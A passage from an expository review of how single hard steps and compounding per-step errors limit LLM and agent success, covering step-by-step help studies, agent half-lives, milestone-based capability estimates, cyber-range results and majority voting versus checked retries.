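The value of r determines how much the low numbers matter. When r is very negative, the result approaches the minimum. When r is 1, it is the ordinary average. When r is 0, it is the geometric mean, which ranks questions in the same order as the product of the 19 numbers and so can be used to test compounding.

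Zhou and colleagues measured how often each formula gave a higher prediction to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. The average rate was 73.8% for the geometric mean, 74.1% for the ordinary average, and 75.7% for a mean with r = 0.25. The best of the three gives low numbers more influence than the ordinary average does, but less than the geometric mean does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the geometric mean may give too much weight to the weakest dimensions. They did not test the minimum.

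The chance of guessing correctly may have distorted this comparison. It is close to zero for an open-ended question, and one value close to zero lowers the geometric mean however able the model is, even though being unable to guess an answer is not a failed step. The differences between the formulas are also small compared with the 83.9% that a trained predictor achieved from the same ratings. The comparison is weak evidence against compounding across broad abilities and provides little evidence about the separate steps of a task.

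### Help with one step after another

In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) looked for the limiting step inside individual problems. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided each problem into steps and solved them. When a smaller model failed the original problem, they gave it the problem again with the first step already done, then with the first two done, and so on until only the last step remained. They used the smallest number of completed steps that led to the right answer to mark the bottleneck.

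In one example, the model must work out how much Janet earns from selling eggs. It has to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the rest by the price. If it still fails when given the number of eggs she uses, but succeeds when also given the number left, An and colleagues conclude that it can do the multiplication alone but cannot combine it with the subtraction.

The tests covered six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the models solved 78% to 94% without help, and no single skill was a strong bottleneck. The count for each skill was low partly because the models failed so few problems. On Math-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the most common bottleneck was translating the problem into algebra, which accounted for 41 to 63 problems per model. The next most common skills accounted for 17 to 29. But each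 model failed more than 400 of the 773 problems, so help with translation alone resolved at most about 15% of its failures.

On a third set, made up of date and time calculations, the difficult steps varied between models. On a group of 61 problems that required converting units and adding durations, Qwen2.5 7B solved 67% without help and Llama 3.2 3B solved 10%. Llama 3.2 3B failed on 59% even when only the last step remained. Models with similar total scores could also have different weaknesses. Qwen2.5 3B and Granite 3.3 8B both solved about 32% of the whole set, but on a group of scheduling problems, Qwen2.5 3B failed on 23% even with full help, while Granite 3.3 8B failed on only 8%.

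The method has trouble distinguishing a weak step from a long task, because each step the researchers supply also leaves the model fewer steps to get wrong. Suppose a model does each of five steps correctly 70% of the time. It solves the problem 17% of the time without help, and 24%, 34%, 49% and 70% when the researchers supply one, two, three and four steps. *STaD* would record a bottleneck for most of its failures, even though the model is equally good at every step. On the date problems, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 22% of the time with help on overlapping time periods, and 44% with additional help on finding free slots. An and colleagues attribute the increase to an interaction between the two skills, but it could also come from having fewer steps left to do.

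Repeated attempts also contribute a little. An and colleagues took problems that the models had solved with the help of supplied results and replaced those results with uninformative text. Three models still solved about 12% of these problems, which suggests that the models needed most of the supplied information.

An and colleagues also tested the steps separately. Arithmetic on durations was one of the better skills on its own, with success rates of 42% to 71%, but it was among the most common bottlenecks in whole problems. They conclude that separate tests overestimate what a model can do in context. Some of their results, however, suggest that separate tests can also underestimate it. The models scored only 11% to 29% on extracting numbers from a text, yet they solved most GSM8K problems, which are written in words. They could not have done so if a required step succeeded that rarely.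 The separate test must therefore have been harder than extraction within a problem, or must have rejected answers that would have been good enough there.

### Whether a few tokens decide long outputs

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, take the idea of a limiting component down to single tokens. They are responding to a familiar argument that long outputs are bound to fail. If a model has a 1% chance of error on every token, and the errors are independent, an output of 1,000 tokens will be entirely correct only 0.004% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues answer that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections. For an output of n tokens, k of them key, they propose

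P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on all others. If 90 of the 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and the model makes no mistakes on the rest, the success rate is 40%.

This is compounding with two kinds of step. It explains why the average error per token can be a poor guide to success, but it doesn't by itself remove the exponential decline with length. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the output, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume. But if the share of key tokens stays between 5% and 10%, their number grows in proportion to length. At 9%, an output of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens, and the success rate falls to 0.01%.

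The ordinary tokens also matter. At an error rate of 0.01% per token, the other 9,100 tokens in that output would all be correct just 40% of the time. Many of these errors may be harmless, as when a model chooses a different word with the same meaning. Tokens where an error is harmless are not required steps, so the formula should leave them out.

The figure of 5% to 10% comes from two studies. One found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. The other found that changing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens in an input can reverse a model's decision. Neither study measured how many tokens in a model's own output would ruin the final answer if they were wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its quantities together on a single benchmark.

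Even accurate values for one model would not show how suddenly success appears as models grow, because the formula does not include scale. If errors on all key tokens shrink at the same rate, having fewer key tokens only moves the rise in success to a smaller scale, as in the power-law calculation for equal steps.

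## Long agent tasks: where attempts stop and what milestones show

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, see the result and act again, often for hundreds of steps. Each run leaves a record of how far the agent got, so researchers can look for the limiting step without supplying the results of earlier steps, unlike in *STaD*, where An and colleagues supplied them. Failed attempts end at many different steps if every step carries the same small risk, but mostly at one step if that step is the obstacle.

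### Where failed attempts end

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a ten-step task, and each attempt ends at the agent's first mistake. The table compares a task whose steps are all equally likely to fail with a task that has one hard step.

| | Equal risk | One hard step |
|---|---|---|
| Step success rates | 80% at every step | 12% at step 4, 99% at the others |
| Attempts that stop at steps 1–3 | 49 | 3 |
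| Attempts that stop at step 4 | 10 | 85 |
| Attempts that stop at steps 5–10 | 30 | 1 |
| **Attempts that finish** | **11** | **11** |
| **Average number of steps completed** | **3.6** | **3.7** |

End-to-end success is the same in both columns, and average progress is almost the same. Only the stopping points differ.

Raw counts of where attempts stop exaggerate the difficulty of early steps, because every attempt reaches step 1 and few reach step 10. In the equal-risk column, 20 attempts stop at step 1 and only 3 at step 10. Even if step 10 had a success rate of 20%, only 11 attempts would stop there. For a fair comparison, the number of attempts that stop at a step should be divided by the number that reached it. With the harder step 10, this gives 20% for step 1 and 80% for step 10.

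*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines where runs stopped in simulated security tasks. In one task, an agent has to find a piece of information, carry out a series of other actions and then use what it found. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only 5 of 15 runs, but nine of the ten failed runs ended before it had found the information, so the low success rate is weak evidence of a memory failure. The model finished five of the six runs in which it found the information, although four of the six required 20 other actions in between.

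When many runs fail at the same point, any of several problems just before it may be the cause. Shao and colleagues tested one suspected cause by giving the model a short message that removed it. In matched runs, they gave an equally long message with no useful content. Over 87 pairs, the helpful message raised the share of runs that found the information from 66% to 95%, and the share that finished from 64% to 94%. The two increases are nearly equal because almost every run that found the information went on to finish.

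The same helpful message made Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, worse at finding the information. It found the information in 79% of runs with that message and in 99% with the useless one. Most of its failures came later, since only 36% of the runs that found the information went on to finish. With the useless message, it finished 44% of the time, less often than the older model, even though it rarely failed at the step that had held the older model back. We may therefore learn little about a model from its predecessor's weakest link.

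### The same risk at every step

Long tasks can defeat an agent without any special obstacle. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software and reasoning tasks of many lengths. If an agent completes tasks of length T half the time, its success rate at length t is

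success(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. Ord took the model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many required parts and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

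The formula also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, which gives 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, while constant risk would make them about three times shorter. After another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to the data, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

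But an average over many tasks can show a falling risk even if the risk is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 320 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 58% on 40-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, that rate would fall to 34% on 80-minute tasks, but it falls only to 45%, because most of the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when the type of curve METR uses is shallow enough, a constant, falling or rising risk within tasks could have produced it.

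Single hard steps can also produce such a curve. Suppose an agent never fails at ordinary steps and always fails at certain hard ones, which occur at random at a constant rate per minute of human work. The share of tasks without a hard step then falls exponentially with task length, so average success follows Ord's formula exactly. This agent fits the strict threshold model, since it either always completes a given task or never does.

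Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases. If the risk is constant within each task, even if it differs between tasks, two runs of length t will both succeed as often as one run of length 2t, because the agent is exposed to the risk for the same total time. If the agent instead always completes some tasks and never completes the rest, two runs will both succeed as often as a single run of the same length.

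METR's data lie between the two. In Zhao's main analysis, the median leading model succeeded in both of two runs at length t about as often as it succeeded in a single run at length 1.3t or 1.4t, depending on which of METR's two data releases he used. Repeated runs therefore have the same outcome more often than they would under equal risk. Hard steps that block nearly every run of some tasks would have this effect, but so would a risk that rises within each task, or a difficulty that grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao argues that distinguishing such explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths. The result also depends on which tasks are included. When the analysis of the newer release includes only tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models differs clearly from constant risk.

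### A long task with identical steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which every step is equally hard. Each model was given a dictionary that assigns a number to every word. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15.

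Accuracy on single steps fell as the runs went on, for two reasons. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, its accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so some of the drop came from the length of the text itself. When they inserted mistakes into the earlier answers, accuracy fell further, so a model's earlier errors also tend to lead to new ones. Earlier errors had this effect on larger models too, but not on models that reason before answering.

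Only the first effect lowers the step success rate as defined here, because that rate counts only attempts in which the earlier steps were right. This effect can also make attempts fail late in a chain even when no step is unusually hard. A gradual rise in risk spreads late failures over many steps, while an unusually hard step concentrates them at that step.

Sinha and colleagues also express equal risk as a formula for the longest task that a model completes at least half the time. If every step succeeds with probability p, that length is

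H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent with p = 99% has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At p = 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. An improvement that would hardly show in a test of single steps makes the feasible task ten times longer. When models had to do many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the same calculation, these lengths correspond to about one error in 3,000 steps and one in 600.

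One hard step changes this relation. Suppose step 20 succeeds 40% of the time and every other step 99.9%. The model then has a 98% chance of completing 19 steps and a 39% chance of completing 20, so H is 19, and perfecting the other steps would not raise it. If the success rate of step 20 rises to 90%, H rises to 588. Much of that increase comes from the 50% cut-off. The chance of completing 20 steps only rises from 39% to 88%, but because it is now above the cut-off, H grows about thirtyfold.

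### Starting an agent at every milestone

If an agent almost never finishes a task, researchers learn little from whole runs. An agent that gets through each of four stages 10% of the time will finish one run in 10,000. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into milestones, which are checkpoints that mark partial progress. They then start the agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measure how often it reaches the next milestone, and multiply the results:

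P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁).

By the chain rule, the probability that an agent completes a task is the product of its probabilities of reaching each milestone, given that it reached the previous ones. A few dozen short runs can then provide an estimate of end-to-end success that would otherwise take thousands of complete runs.

The method can give a very low upper bound on an agent's success rate even when the agent fails every run at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had assumed before the test that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at each milestone. From that assumption and the results, they calculated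 a 97.5% probability that the success rate for the whole task was below one in 2,700.

This bound is low mainly because the agent must pass all four milestones, so their success rates are multiplied together. Ten failures at any one milestone still allow a success rate there of up to 28%. Under the same kind of assumption, forty failed runs of the whole task would only lower the upper bound to about one in 12. The record also doesn't show a weakest link, since the agent failed equally often at each milestone.

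### When the agent finds another way

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues compared success rates estimated from milestones with the measured success rates of whole runs. They used ten tasks in which each part depends on the one before, and collected 100 whole runs per task and 100 samples per milestone. When a run counted as a success only if the agent answered every milestone correctly and in order, the estimate matched the measured rate within its margin of error on nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate matched on three tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

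Their explanation is that agents can succeed without following the milestones. An agent can fill in a crossword in many orders, and a programmer repairing a large program may have several sensible places to start. The method counts only successes along the prescribed path.

The error can be largest when one milestone looks like a severe obstacle. Suppose an agent passes three milestones at rates of 90%, 90% and 10%. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 8%. But in a fifth of whole runs, the agent takes another route that skips the hard milestone and works half the time. The true success rate is then 16%, twice the estimate. If the agent passed the hard milestone only 1% of the time, the estimate would be 0.8% and the true rate 11%. An evaluator who looked only at the milestones would conclude that the hard one was holding the agent back, although most of the agent's successful runs avoided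 that milestone.

The starting point can also bias the estimate. Phuong and colleagues started the agent from human-written solutions to the earlier stages, while Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own successful runs. A tidy human solution may be easier to continue from than the agent's own work, which would make the estimate too high.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for milestones that an agent never passed. A human expert looks through several of the model's proposed actions, starting with the most probable, and picks the first that seems to make progress. If that is the i-th proposal, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even a good first proposal halves the estimate, so ten of them in a row would give about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on every task, and by more than the milestone method did.

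### What a failure costs

A deployed agent may be able to try again many times. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures on "Implement paper" to calculate how many attempts such an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt.

The limit on attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the data support a limit of 169 attempts by an algebraic argument, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is 10.

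The gap is large because an agent that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes. The forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, the first agent has a one in 16,600 chance of succeeding each time it starts, and the second has a 0.8% chance in ten attempts.

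The rule also affects how much the weakest link matters. Suppose an agent passes each of the first three milestones half the time and the fourth 1% of the time. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs 106 attempts on average, 100 of them at the fourth milestone, and perfecting the first three would save only three attempts. If it has to start again after each failure, it needs 1,500 attempts on average, and perfecting the first three would reduce this to 400. The hard milestone accounts for almost all the attempts only if the agent does not have to repeat the easy ones. Systems that check and retry individual steps avoid this repetition.

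These limits assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route, so the problem that Højmark and colleagues found applies here too. The limits also assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state both conditions and note that the milestone test does not check the second.

### Average progress and finished runs

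The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which each task is a chain of steps. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

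A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The increase from 3 finished runs to 6 could be chance, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

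Average progress and completion rate measure different things, but even together they don't show where an obstacle lies. The first version of Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each. All seven may have stopped near step 18, or some may have stopped near the start and others near the end. A constant 2.4% risk of failure at each step would also give an average of 22 steps per attempt. The expected number of finished runs would then be between four and five out of ten, and the observed three is well within the range of chance.

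The assumption that every step is equally risky fits Opus 4.6 slightly less well. An average of 16 steps implies a risk of about 4.7% per step. An agent with that risk would finish about two runs in ten on average, and would finish none in ten about 9% of the time. This weakly suggests that later steps were harder for Opus 4.6, but the limit of 100 million tokens per run could have the same effect. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so some runs may have ended because the agent had used up its tokens on earlier steps.

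AISI's charts show the average number of completed steps and the range from the worst run to the best. To locate an obstacle, we would need to know how many runs reached each step and how many stopped there. Scores by milestone would give only part of this information, because *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If many runs stopped before one milestone, the cause could be a single hard step or several moderately hard ones.

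The second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that steps differ in difficulty. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If each step were as likely to fail as a step in the longer range, the first version of Mythos Preview would have finished Cooling Tower about 77% of the time and the newer version about 89%. But the first version never finished it, and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A step in one range may involve much more work than a step in the other, in which case the number of steps is a poor measure of a task's difficulty.

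For the first version, AISI did report roughly where the model got stuck. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model had trouble with sections involving ordinary computer systems, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment. A reader who saw only the final score would have inferred the wrong weakness, as with the Gemini model that never found the information it was supposed to remember.

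### Bottlenecks in risk assessment

Evaluators also use bottlenecks to judge how much a model increases the danger from misuse. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They divide typical attacks into stages and call a stage a key bottleneck if attackers face significant hurdles there. For each stage, they consider how much time, labour and expertise people need, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They then design tests of whether a model could greatly reduce the effort needed for the bottleneck stages.

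Suppose an operation has three stages that take a day each and a fourth that takes 20 days. A model that does the first three instantly reduces the total from 23 days to 20, a saving of 13%. A model that speeds up only the fourth stage, from 20 days to two, reduces the total to five days, a saving of 78%. The second model is the greater concern, even if it fails at the other three stages and so could never complete the operation alone.

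A bottleneck in this sense is the stage that demands the most of people, which may not be the step the model does worst. The difference matters because a person can take over where the model fails, so a low end-to-end success rate for the model alone does not establish that the risk is low.

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 problems to test bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly help with a serious one. The model dates from early 2025, and the range results of 2026 show how quickly such a conclusion can go out of date.

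The framework's final stage combines the results into one score, possibly weighting each stage by how common or critical it is. The choice of weights can hide the bottleneck again. In the 23-day example, a plain average of the savings at each stage gives 75% for the model that removes the three short stages and 22.5% for the model that shortens the long one, which reverses their true order. Weighting each stage by the time it takes people gives the correct savings of 13% and 78%.

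## Systems that vote or retry: how error correction creates thresholds

A system built around a language model can have the model attempt each step several times and take a vote, or it can test each answer and retry until one passes. If a step improves gradually with scale, both methods can make it go from failure to success over a much narrower range of scale. With voting, this change happens near the point where a single attempt succeeds half the time, while with a reliable checker it can happen at a far lower success rate.

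### A race between two answers

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule under which the system samples answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the votes are independent, and the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one.

If the correct answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes of its own, so that exact sequence of votes has probability p^(w+k) (1−p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1−p)^(w+k) p^w. The first probability is (p/(1−p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every sequence that ends in a correct win has exactly one such partner, so the odds of a correct win are also (p/(1−p))^k, and

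P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

| Success rate of one attempt | With a lead of 3 votes | With a lead of 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 23% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 93% | 99.98% |

Voting raises accuracy when each vote is more than 50% likely to be correct and lowers it when each is less than 50% likely, because taking more votes gives the more common answer a better chance of winning, even if that answer is wrong.

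Suppose a task has nine steps with a 90% success rate and one with 40%. The model completes the task 15% of the time without voting, and 1.7% of the time if the system votes on every step until one answer leads by 10. If the success rate on the hard step improves to 60%, the model completes the task 23% of the time without voting and 98% with it. As the required lead k grows, the chain approaches the strict threshold model, in which it succeeds exactly when the success rate on its hardest step is above one half.

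However, a step with a success rate just above one half needs many votes. With a lead of 10, a step at 90% takes about 12 votes on average and a step at 60% takes about 48. For systems that take a fixed number of votes per step, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number enough for a reliable chain grows as the inverse square of the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most common wrong one. A gap of 2 percentage points therefore takes about 100 times as many votes as a gap of 20, so a system that can take only a limited number of votes needs a success rate somewhat above one half.

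The threshold can also be lower than one half, because the wrong votes may be split among several answers. One half is the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same answer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that a large enough vote almost always picks the correct answer if the model gives that answer more often than any single wrong one, and almost never does if the model gives some wrong answer more often. If the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that 100 votes will pick the correct answer more than 96% of the time.

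### Retries with a reliable checker

Some steps come with a test, such as a proof checker or a program that must run. Suppose the test never makes a mistake and the system makes up to r independent attempts, stopping at the first one that passes. All r attempts fail with probability (1−p)^r, so

success = 1 − (1−p)^r.

For large r, the chance that at least one of r attempts succeeds is about 10% when each attempt's success rate p is 0.1/r, 63% when p = 1/r and 90% when p = 2.3/r. The threshold is near p = 1/r, so allowing ten times as many attempts lowers it by a factor of ten, while adding voters to a majority vote leaves the threshold at one half.

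The table shows how both methods affect the 10–90 width in scale for the two single-step curves used earlier. Voting here is between the correct answer and one wrong answer.

| Method | Logistic step: width | Logistic step: midpoint | Power-law step (a = 0.5): width | Power-law step: midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 81-fold | – | 480-fold | – |
| Vote with a lead of 3 | 4.3-fold | unchanged | 8.2-fold | unchanged |
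| Vote with a lead of 10 | 1.6-fold | unchanged | 1.9-fold | unchanged |
| Up to 10 checked attempts | 24-fold | 14 times smaller | 8.3-fold | 15 times smaller |
| Up to 100 checked attempts | 22-fold | 144 times smaller | 3.3-fold | 52 times smaller |

For a logistic step, allowing ten checked attempts narrows the rise in success rate as much as requiring ten steps does, but moves its midpoint to smaller models instead of larger ones. Further attempts move the rise to still smaller models but barely narrow it. For a power-law step, further attempts also keep narrowing the rise, because exp(−c N^−a) falls very steeply at small scales. To find out which curve better fits a real step, researchers would have to measure success rates well below 1%, which takes thousands of attempts per step.

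### Why a vote can fail where a checker succeeds

If a model gets a step right 5% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a reliable checker raises the success rate to 40% with 10 attempts and 99.4% with 100. The checker supplies information that the model's answers don't contain. A vote that requires a lead of 10 almost never succeeds, because voting can only identify the most common answer, which here is wrong.

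More varied attempts therefore affect the two methods differently. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that variety helps a system with a checker if it gives the correct answer some chance of appearing. Variety can make a vote less accurate if it draws enough votes away from the correct answer for a wrong one to overtake it.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a majority vote among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stays near 43% accuracy on the MATH benchmark, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer reaches 98%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that majority voting and reward models, networks trained to score answers, stopped improving before 100 attempts, even though further attempts produced correct answers to more problems.

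Retries also help less than an average success rate suggests. The same Llama model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give a 96% chance of success in ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Using each problem's own success rate, Iyengar calculates a 61% chance. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, which need far more than ten attempts.

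Real checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits an answer that passed. Iyengar shows that with unlimited attempts, success approaches

τp / (τp + f(1−p)).

With τ = 95% and f = 5%, this limit is 93% for a step that the model gets right 40% of the time, 50% for a step at 5%, and 16% for a step at 1%. A larger budget can therefore no longer move the threshold below about 5%, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. The checker's mistakes reduce reliability most at the weakest link, because most of the answers it checks there are wrong.

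Using several checkers may not solve the problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote would accept those answers.

In a long chain, even rare mistakes by the checker add up. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* considers a system that keeps each accepted result and retries only the current step, like an agent that keeps the milestones it has passed. If the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of accepted results are wrong, then n steps with up to r attempts each all succeed with probability at least

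[(1 − ρ^r)(1 − α)]^n.

More attempts shrink ρ^r but don't change α. To guarantee 95% success over 100 steps, α must be below about one in 2,000, however many attempts the system is allowed. This is a worst-case requirement, and a system that can repair earlier mistakes may succeed with a less accurate checker.

Checkers can create another kind of threshold if they test several parts of a task together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models a task as many yes-or-no claims that agents try to settle. When an agent leaves a claim open, a check on a group of claims can sometimes settle it from the others, and the settled claim can then help with further checks. This process settles nearly every claim if the rates of missing answers, failed checks and lost messages stay within a critical limit, and stalls if they don't. The model excludes confident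 mistakes, so its threshold applies only where checkers may fail to answer but never approve something false.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made separate calls to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Two answers counted as votes for the same candidate only if they matched exactly. The system then passed the winning position to the next step without the history of earlier moves.

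Before the full run, they estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists the lead that each model would need for a 95% chance of completing the puzzle:

| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 votes |
| gpt-4.1-mini (with little randomness) | 0.22% | 3 votes |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 votes |
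| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 votes |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 votes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | no lead is enough |

At 0.22% errors per step, the chance of completing a million moves without voting is less than one in 10^1000. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, requiring the winning answer to lead by 2 votes raises that chance to 0.6%, and requiring a lead of 3 raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a chain a thousand times longer would need a lead of 4 at the same error rate. MAKER used a lead of 3 and completed the puzzle without an error.

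Voting on larger pieces of the task would have cost much more. Two long answers rarely match exactly unless both are entirely correct, so the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each answer. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves, for the same lead in votes.

The errors were spread slightly unevenly across steps. In two preliminary runs over the same 10,000 steps, gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same step twice. This is consistent with independent errors, but a sample of 10,000 can easily miss a few very hard steps among a million. In the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if every step were equally risky.

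The most difficult step was number 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disc of one stack for the top one and moved disc 13 instead of disc 2. These answers agreed on the move but wrote down the resulting position differently, so they counted as two candidates. The correct answer won partly because this split the wrong votes. With three candidates, 18 votes and a winning lead of 3, the winner must have received between 8 and 10 votes, so the model was wrong about half the time on this step, compared with about 0.2% on average.

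MAKER reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format and asking again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Overlong answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Discarding malformed answers also left fewer such steps than repairing their format did. The filter can remove a wrong answer without having the right one to compare it with, which matters most on the few steps where wrong answers might otherwise win the vote.

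### Steps that more votes cannot fix

The million-step run is strong evidence that voting can remove small errors from a very long chain, but it doesn't show that voting can overcome a hard step, because the correct answer won the vote at every step. If the model had been right only 40% of the time on one step, and its wrong answers there had all been the same, the chance of finishing would have fallen from 99% to 23%. Raising the lead needed to win from 3 votes to 10 would have lowered it further, to 1.7%.

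Meyerson and colleagues chose a puzzle with nearly uniform steps and supplied the strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, also describes the result as carrying out a known plan. In a smaller experiment, the researchers also let agents vote on how to divide a multiplication problem into parts. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. These tasks are far shorter than the puzzle, so the results provide little evidence about planning over a million steps.

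In the Checkers Jumping results in *LEAD*, the steps are less uniform, and voting helped much less when some of them had error rates above one half. With 11 pieces on each side, voting with a lead of 3 raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces, where some steps exceed that error rate, it raised the rate only from 0% to 16%. A single step that the model gets right 37% of the time would be enough to hold success at that level, even with voting. On two of the hardest steps in a larger puzzle, o4-mini's main mistake was to leave one piece out of a long row of identical pieces. Such mistakes tend to produce the same wrong answer, so additional votes reinforce it.

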